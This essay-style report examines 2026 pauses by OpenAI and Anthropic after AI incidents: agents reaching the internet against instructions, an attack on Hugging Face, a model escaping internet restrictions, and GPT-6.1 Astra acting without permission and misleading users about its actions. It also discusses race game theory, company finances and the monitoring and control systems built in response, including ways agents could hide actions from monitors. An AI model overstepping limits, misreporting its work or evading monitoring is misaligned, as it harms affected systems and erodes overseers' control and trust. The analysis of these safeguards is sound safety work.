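Less encouragingly, OpenAI released Astra on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said it had significantly strengthened the protections against misuse. It first gave access to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI had not announced a launch date before the slowdown, so outsiders can't tell how much the slowdown delayed the release.

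The UK AI Security Institute also found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had released a model that looked worse than older ones on a kind of misconduct closely related to the Hugging Face attack, though it could reasonably reply that safeguards around a released model make such behaviour less dangerous.

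### The pause Anthropic had not mentioned

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions. It said the earliest incidents dated from April, so it had missed them for about three months. A mistake in an outside tester's setup had left the models connected to the internet, so they had not broken out of anything, but their instructions told them they had no access. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

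Ten days later, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. When OpenAI announced its pause the following week, Axios said the companies were publicly diverging and that OpenAI had backed down first.

But Anthropic had paused some training too. On August 31, it revealed that it had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents. It had also paused hacking tests of those models by outside testers and, briefly, its own tests. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, though some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

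The timing suggests that this partial pause was already under way, or had only just ended, when Anthropic said it didn't need to pause. Anthropic could argue that it meant a full pause. That would fit its statement to Axios, reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), that it wanted time to install monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Either way, outsiders were comparing the two companies without knowing that both had paused some training. A company can therefore pause without outsiders knowing, though critics usually worry that it will claim to be pausing when it isn't.

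Anthropic's arrangement for an outside investigation was better than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic, METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and staff would be allowed to share confidential information. METR could also look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### OpenAI's September halt and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most powerful models, and told the public on September 25.

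OpenAI noticed this incident far sooner than it had noticed the Hugging Face attack, and it responded with a broader halt although the agent had done much less. But OpenAI was slow to stop the run by its own standards. Under the rules it had published in August, staff who received the most serious kind of alert had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this was that kind of alert, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

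During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, on October 1 (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. That is a fairly low bar, since it doesn't rule out a nontrivial attack like the one on Hugging Face.

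Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

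OpenAI separately cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, having planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be risky, and misled users about what it had done. It was worse than its predecessors in these respects, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

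Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was otherwise an improvement, as it wrote better, could do complex jobs by itself and was less likely to give up when work got hard. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and making it respect limits. The Hugging Face agents were an earlier example of the harm that persistence without limits could cause.

This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of a developer giving up a product because of misalignment. The model was weeks from launch, and news of the cancellation came on the same day that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. It still counts only as a withheld release on the scale, and OpenAI lost less than the word "cancelled" suggests, because it planned to reuse the base model, with more reinforcement learning, for later GPT-6 models. Customers who had been expecting a better Astra in October got GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

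### What happened to OpenAI's largest run

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever started the large training run it put on hold that summer, which was still on hold on August 26. A week later, OpenAI said it had built GPT-6 Astra on its largest-ever training run, using more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was almost certainly a different run, since Astra was already in testing by early August.

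The Tribune and The Straits Times report that frontier training resumed on October 1, but neither mentions the largest planned run. If OpenAI restarted that run at the same time, the hold lasted at least six weeks from the August 18 announcement. OpenAI's November agreement with METR covers its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that such a run was under way or planned by then, though it may not have been the one put on hold.

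The hold on the largest run could be OpenAI's most drastic measure of the year. Giving up that run for months would set back the whole next generation of models, while a two-week pause delays models that are nearly finished. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. The decision would be easier to judge if OpenAI said when the run began and what that evidence was.

### Anthropic's November delay

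On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that better protect the model's weights. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News. Amodei said setbacks in launching models inside the company and to customers had caused "costly delays".

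Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones. If a new model would double the speed of research, the wait sets Anthropic's research back about seven days, compared with 45 under the law that Amodei wants. Even a trial with this shorter wait could reveal practical problems with the policy, such as staff disagreeing about which work counts as safety research.

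Anthropic's pretraining delay is the only pause of the year that lasts more than a month and didn't follow a specific incident. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the August pauses but asked companies to pause proactively next time, which is roughly what Anthropic's delay does.

This measure belongs near the top of the scale, next to pausing a training run, but it may delay progress by less than six weeks because Anthropic can continue reinforcement learning on its existing models. OpenAI's pauses were shorter but stopped reinforcement learning.

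The hold on releases has no announced end date. Anthropic appears to have models to hold back, since Kaplan's charts included three unreleased ones. But developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so this doesn't show that any of the three is late.

### The cases compared

| Case | What prompted it | Measure | Length | What continued | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
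| **Claude Mythos** | Ability to exploit software flaws | Restricted release | Months; still restricted in August | Internal use and access for partners | Partners could use the model |
| **OpenAI, July–August** | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Paused training and restricted internal use | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Products, smaller runs and other research | METR and Redwood studied the attack, but not the fixes |
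| **Anthropic, August** | Unauthorised access during hacking tests | Paused higher-risk training and some tests | Several weeks; longer for some environments | Products and other training | METR agreed to investigate the incidents |
| **OpenAI, September** | A model got around internet restrictions | Halted frontier training, evaluations and tool use | 11 days | Products, including new releases | None announced for the decision to restart |
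| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | Overstepping its permissions and misreporting its actions | Cancelled release | Permanent for this version | Work on later models from the same base | None announced |
| **Anthropic, November** | No specific incident | Delayed pretraining, held releases and added a 14-day wait | At least six weeks for pretraining; no end date for the release hold | Work on existing models | METR's embedded team might be able to check |

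No developer ended its frontier development, which would have been the most drastic measure. The pauses in training got less outside scrutiny than the incidents that led to them. METR and Redwood learned a lot about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI decided by itself when it was safe to continue.

### What did not slow down

Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, the last on November 18. Meta was already pressing ahead in August, when PYMNTS published *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October and had added the cheaper Muse Ember by November 9.

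Neither Google nor Meta announced a training pause like OpenAI's, although Axios reported in August that every major AI lab had disclosed a recent cyber incident. They may have paused something privately, as Anthropic did. But Amodei's hope that a careful company will improve its rivals depends on those rivals copying it, and there is little sign that Google or Meta copied the pauses. Both companies' chief executives did sign the White House accord, and Meta's chief AI scientist signed the employees' letter.

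OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models too. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the second half of September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Those releases came during the 11-day halt, or at most a day or so before it. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 and updated Mythos and Fable that autumn.

These releases don't prove that the pauses were fake, because a company can sell a finished model while its next one is on hold. That is one of the cheaper ways to pause, since money keeps coming in. But customers saw very little sign of a slowdown, and judging by its products in the autumn of 2026, the industry seemed to be moving as fast as ever.

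### Real sacrifices or short breaks

Developers arguably now give up substantial time for safety. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning total 25 days, which could be up to 40% of a two-month lead over competitors, but less than 10% of a nine-month lead. Anthropic's six-week delay could use up about 70% of a two-month lead, or 15% of a nine-month one. These are upper limits, because much of the companies' other work continued. For a company with only a two-month lead, though, the pauses would count as drastic measures.

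The companies also seem to have become quicker to act. In May, OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet and kept training. In September, it stopped all frontier training after one agent contacted a chatbot. By November, Anthropic was delaying a run without any incident prompting it. Another public attack after July would have badly damaged OpenAI, so its caution may have been partly self-interested. Still, it acted much more cautiously than the companies in Shlegeris's pessimistic scenarios.

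The other reading is that the pauses were short and outsiders cannot check them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step in an interview with Nolan. But he wanted pacing to be predictable and verifiable rather than a series of "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and he thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. In each case the company decided what counted as dangerous, how much to stop and when to restart, and it was usually the main source for what it had done.

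OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's pause in August gave engineers time to strengthen test environments and install monitoring, which they already knew how to do. A company that stops for two weeks to make a two-week repair shows that it will accept some delay, but not that it would stop for a year if it caught its best model scheming and nobody knew how to fix it.

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to testing that, because the problem was the model's own behaviour. To its credit, OpenAI withheld the model. But the company had an obvious next step, training the base model further, and GPT-6 Astra was already on sale.

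The sceptical reading therefore seems closer to the truth about long stops, but the record refutes the stronger claim that developers won't stop for anything. Shlegeris never quite made that claim, and no company in 2026 faced the long sacrifice he doubts they would make.

A pause that continued after it became seriously inconvenient would be much better evidence. Ideally, the company would publish its conditions for restarting before it knew whether it could meet them, and an outside evaluator would report that it had not met them. If the company stayed paused while a rival released a stronger model, it would be hard to deny that it was giving up its lead for safety. The sceptics would be right if it loosened the conditions or restarted without meeting them.

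Anthropic's January start date could partly test whether safety is determining its schedule. METR's embedded team might be able to find out whether Anthropic had really planned to start in November and what it had to finish before starting in January. If Anthropic isn't ready by then and delays again, that would be fairly strong evidence that safety is determining the schedule. If it starts on time with everything finished, outsiders will learn much less, because a company that never meant to wait longer than six weeks would do the same.

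## What a developer gains and loses by slowing down

Most of the pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks. The companies' leaders may not take the danger seriously enough, but even leaders who take it very seriously could choose short pauses, because a company that slows down bears most of the loss while everyone shares the benefit. Researchers were using game theory to study this problem long before any company had a model that warranted a pause.

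### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

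A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The paper calls e "enmity". A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to take fewer precautions than the leader by at least Δ, so its own AI would work with probability s − Δ at most. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these are equal, which gives:

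leader's safety = Δ / e (up to a maximum of 1)

The leader can therefore be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls by half, it can raise its safety level to 0.6.

The paper's formulas also show how the danger changes with the number of teams and what they know. With µ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

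| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, full enmity** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, full enmity** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, half enmity** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, half enmity** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These results aren't forecasts, but in the model, extra teams and extra information usually make the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic published capability curves in late 2026 to help the industry agree on limits. In this model, publishing them would only add to the danger. But the model leaves out agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

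Companies could also reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a proposal for companies to share extreme profits. A company that would get part of the winner's profits has less reason to take risks to win.

### Waiting only if the other side waits

People who favour racing often think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing brings serious risks, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. If the risks are high enough, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

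Two developers are level. Winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both delay to do safety work, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 10%. A developer that races while the other delays is sure to win, but the risk rises to 50%. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and the risk is also 50%. The value of each outcome to developer A is:

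| | B delays | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 |
| **A races** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 |

If B delays, A does better by delaying too, but if B races, A does better by racing. B is in the same position. Both would prefer to delay together, but A loses a lot if it delays and B doesn't. If p is the chance that B delays, A should delay only if:

54p + 10(1 − p) > 50p + 30(1 − p)

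This means p has to be above 83%. Two developers could both want to delay and still race because neither is sure enough that the other will delay.

Embedded evaluators could make A more confident that B is really delaying. They could also limit A's losses if B cheats, because A would find out quickly and start racing again. If that raised A's payoff when B cheats from 10 to 28, A would need to be only 33% sure that B is delaying to justify delaying too.

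If A's lead is big enough for A to finish its safety work and still win, A doesn't need to trust B, because delaying is worth 90 to A and racing is worth 50 whatever B does. The payoffs of the original game apply again if the lead is shorter than the delay.

The result also depends on how dangerous the developers think racing is. If they put the risk from a hurried model below 46%, racing alone is worth more than 54, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma after all. Verification won't persuade a company to wait if it thinks the risk is that low.

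Liability might change what a developer gains or loses by slowing down. Suppose racing carries a 30% risk of disaster, and a disaster now leads to a penalty of 200. The two developers could split the penalty, or the one that caused the disaster could pay all of it.

| Value to A | No penalty | Each pays 100 | Whoever caused it pays 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both delay** | 54 | 44 | 44 |
| **A races, B delays** | 70 | 40 | 10 |
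| **A delays, B races** | 14 | −16 | 14 |
| **Both race** | 42 | 12 | 12 |

Sharing the penalty makes A willing to delay if B does. But if B races, A still gains 28 by racing too, the same as without a penalty, because it would have to pay for B's disaster anyway. Making the penalty bigger doesn't change this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that even an enormous shared catastrophe may not deter racing when the winner gains a big advantage. If only the developer at fault pays, A does better by delaying, whether or not B races. But the penalty in this example is twice the value of winning, and a real company might not be able to pay that much after a disaster.

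### How long the leads are

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk notes that the usual estimate of the American lead, seven months, comes from the research group Epoch AI and is based on release dates. The article adds two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

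A six-week delay therefore uses up a much larger share of a typical lead over an American rival than over a Chinese one, so a developer that delays will usually have to worry about other American companies first. American law and outside evaluators can also reach those companies most easily, so a modest joint delay doesn't require China to take part.

A developer can also lose its lead in capability faster than it loses customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but the cost of switching to a rival lasts longer. Many businesses have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, deep into their systems, and they won't all leave because a competitor is ahead for a few weeks.

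### What Anthropic can afford

Anthropic's public listing on November 19 makes it the easiest developer to assess. OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman has signalled that the company won't list while safety risks are mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

| Anthropic's finances | Amount |
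|---|---|
| **Revenue, 2025** | $4.6 billion |
| **Revenue, first half of 2026** | $16.3 billion |
| **Revenue, third quarter of 2026** | about $17 billion |
| **Cash and short-term investments, June 30** | about $132 billion |
| **Raised in the listing** | $81 billion |
| **Computing commitments** | roughly $800 billion |

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72 billion of that was mostly an accounting charge caused by the company's rise in value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most and notes that it has spent very little of the money it raised.

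Most of a developer's spending commitments continue during a pause. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the computing power it ordered, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, it would owe over $4 billion during a six-week pause in training, though it could still use the chips to serve customers.

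The bigger cost is probably lost growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter. If that rate continued and a six-week delay pushed all later growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay. For a quarter with revenue like the third's, that is about $2.7 billion. This estimate is high because Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models during the delay.

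A long pause would be much harder. Anthropic's $800 billion in commitments would come to $80 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, but the company earns only about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. It is counting on growth to pay its bills. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default. It has enough cash for a pause of several months, and would probably worry about falling behind long before it ran out of money.

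### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic first disclosed its pretraining delay, which it put at more than a month, in its prospectus of October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Delays could also postpone revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

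But Anthropic also told investors that it has to keep up. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it can't. Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. These positions are compatible if people stay involved, but Anthropic still has a strong commercial reason to reduce human involvement as far as it can without eliminating it.

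Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The State of AI argues that these warnings mean more than Anthropic's earlier ones because the company can be legally liable for what it tells investors. That makes outright lies unlikely. But companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length doesn't show how worried Anthropic's leaders are.

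The specific facts are more useful. For example, the prospectus revealed that the test sessions in which four Anthropic models reached external computer systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A public company has to disclose more facts like this than a private one.

### What the share price shows

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they fell as low as $73.85 in the first week. On November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, they rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. By December 3 they had reached a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

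The rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors reward caution, or even that they don't mind it. Tech Trenches writes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, but the shares might have risen even more without it. Other events could also explain the rise. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, which forces some funds to buy the stock, and the shares had already been recovering for three days. Cybersecurity stocks rose that day too, including CrowdStrike by 8.3% and Cloudflare by 11.8%, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). A companion article, also called *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), reports that the investment site Motley Fool said the essay was not driving the share price.

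Investors also knew about most of the delay before they could buy shares, because it was in the prospectus. The essay added details, such as the hold on releases, but the first public price should already have reflected a delay of more than a month.

Even a completely unexpected delay would have been hard to see in the share price. Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion, so a $5 billion loss would have lowered the price by only about 0.4%, or roughly 40 cents, on a day when it rose by more than $14.

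### Staff, customers and the cost of an incident

Developers also lose something by going too fast, and the most immediate loss may be staff. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had left OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nairametrics, 2026) quotes a thread in which he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

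Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that companies can't avoid compromising on safety while they compete, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. This resembles the trap in the two-developer example. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

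Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days of Coxon's resignation. There is no evidence that Coxon caused this, and Anthropic had already suggested a slowdown in June. But Alberto credits him with helping to make safety a mainstream concern. Coxon had also worked on making models more capable, so his employer couldn't dismiss him as a safety researcher without that experience.

It is unclear how much power this gives other staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and earned $6.6 million a year for each of them, so it can easily afford to pay people to stay. But a higher salary may not persuade someone who thinks the work could kill everyone. Many employees also own shares, which gives them a reason to want fast growth. Restrictions on selling shares begin to end on December 15, after which more employees could afford to leave.

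Customers give developers reasons both to hurry and to slow down, because they want the best model but also need to trust it with their systems. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, and neither was locked into a long-term contract. A serious incident involving one of them could cost Anthropic far more than a few weeks' delay.

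Lawsuits could also be expensive. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm caused by its models. For comparison, Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That is several times the estimated cost of a six-week delay, though a developer has to weigh the certain cost of a delay against a disaster that may never happen.

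Some of the damage from an incident would fall on every developer. Anthropic warned investors that an accident at another company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Like the shared penalty in the example, this risk gives a company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but much less reason to slow down alone if they won't. The lawsuits against OpenAI do more to encourage caution because OpenAI would pay for its own conduct.

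Neither kind of loss can deter a developer if nobody finds out what happened. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google said in September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May.

### What leaders are allowed to give up

Anthropic's leaders can't plausibly say that shareholders would stop them from slowing down. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that this balancing could mean delaying or abandoning opportunities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of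 this.

Public shareholders don't have the votes to object either. A company run by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove most of the board. Its appointees have been a majority of the board since April, as the business ethicist Kingston notes.

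The founders could therefore order a long pause even if most other shareholders opposed it. They also have less to lose personally than the value of their shares would suggest, because they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Each owned about $25 billion in shares at the November 30 price. If a pause reduced the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2.5 billion on paper, but only $500 million of that would come from what they plan to keep.

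It is less clear who could order a pause if the founders didn't want one. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, though the directors it elects presumably could. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb considers five possible checks on the next training run, including customers, computing partners and public shareholders, and thinks only the trust might still work. Mowshowitz is more doubtful. He finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trustees seem better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

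OpenAI's for-profit company is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation, but its rules are stricter in one respect. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee can also halt a release. But these powers matter only if the directors decide that something is dangerous enough to use them.

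Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are ordinary corporations with no special duty to humanity. Their directors can still give up short-term profit if they can argue that doing so serves the company in the long run. Founders with extra votes control both companies, and SpaceX's listing left Elon Musk in a similar position. So a few people at each of these developers could choose to slow down, and the law would mostly allow it.

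### The cynical reading

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are. The accusation returned in June, when the company suggested a global slowdown days after filing confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Tech Trenches makes this case most fully, pointing out that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came around the time of a product launch or a financial event.

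The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic has so many launches and financial events. Between Amodei's two essays, it released Opus 5.5 on September 22, published its prospectus on October 26, released new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, and listed its shares on November 19. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 were within 11 days of one of these events, so an essay published on most days in that period would have looked suspicious.

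The charge that slowing down would protect Anthropic's market position is harder to test, because a cynic could make it whether Anthropic was ahead or behind. If everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, but a company that is behind would also benefit if it used the time to catch up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, which is when Amodei first called for pacing.

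The best evidence for the cynics is a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state rules, and Amodei's November principles are much stricter than the draft. But when a company asks for weaker rules in private than in public, the private request is probably better evidence of what it will accept.

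But Anthropic has made some sacrifices that its rivals did not have to match. Amodei says that it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. The delay also advertised how powerful Mythos was, but that was a lot of lead to give up for publicity. The November delay could cost billions of dollars if it slows growth. OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release were sacrifices too, but the company was facing lawsuits that gave it other reasons to look careful.

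The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) says the gap between those 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants for everyone reflects pressure from investors and competitors. The two-developer example could also explain the gap, since in it a company that sincerely wants a long delay accepts only a short one until its rivals agree to wait too. Cynical and sincere companies would both call for a joint slowdown, so these calls are weak evidence of motive, and the delays a company accepts alone are better evidence. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted delays that cost them real money, but neither has clearly lost its place at the frontier as a result.

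## What incremental safety work has achieved inside developers

In 2026, developers spent far more time running their models than pausing them, so they depended on safeguards that could operate while the models were in use. Most of these safeguards came from incremental research, and the companies have now published enough about their failures to show where the safeguards did and didn't help.

### What was in place before July

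OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and its biggest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its riskiest work. But in August it acknowledged that this monitoring had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. The Hugging Face attack grew out of a hacking test.

Anthropic monitored its staff's coding agents and had spent over a year building tools to catch models gaming their rewards, but in April 2026 it admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. For example, some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's chain of thought, which can teach the model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic did not think the errors were dangerous yet, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

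That month, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The transfer of about 150 product engineers was part of this effort. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic later wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside testers. It usually checked only a sample of the evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

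So both companies monitored training and everyday use more closely than tests, where their worst known incidents happened. Relying on a sealed environment is especially risky in hacking tests, because they encourage a model to persist and get around obstacles, often with its usual safeguards off.

### What the companies added

By August 18, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models used tools, and for any use of Astra with tools. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more expensive automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing something suspicious, so the target doesn't cover activity the system misses.

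According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI has not said what share of its computing power goes to work that carries the 20% monitoring overhead, but it has said it won't pass the cost on to customers.

Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It installed a version of this system in its higher-risk training environments and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It also asked outside testers to check that their environments were sealed and their tasks were solvable, since agents given impossible tasks are more likely to look for solutions outside the environment.

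In November, Amodei announced that more than 100 technical employees, including some senior technical leads, were moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens of others had already moved in an earlier transfer. Amodei also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

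That number is better evidence of effort than of security, because Amodei didn't say how serious the flaws were and nobody knows how many are left. He said the number was typical of what companies across the industry were finding when they used AI to search for flaws.

### What ten people could have done

These measures require much more than the budget of the ten-person inside team in Shlegeris's scenario. With a 20% overhead, either the 3% budget he imagined or Shah's 0.3% would cover only a fraction of a company's work, so the team would have to monitor selectively or find a method with less overhead.

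The difference in staff is also large. The 100 people in Anthropic's second transfer are about 2% of the company, while ten people would be about 0.2%.

The ten would also lack the authority to take measures like Anthropic's. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, froze changes to its training environments and stopped work on most new features. These measures made other people's work harder, and a careless company would not let the ten impose them.

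But some useful work needed only a few people. Anthropic's monitoring picks out about 50 sessions a week for its control researchers to read, according to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Ten people could read them all by taking five each. An Anthropic employee also arranged for a researcher from METR to try to defeat the company's monitoring from the inside. In three weeks, the researcher found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. This is quite good evidence for Shlegeris's claim that a few people can accomplish a lot, although Anthropic was much more willing to listen than the company in his scenario.

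### What outside reviewers found

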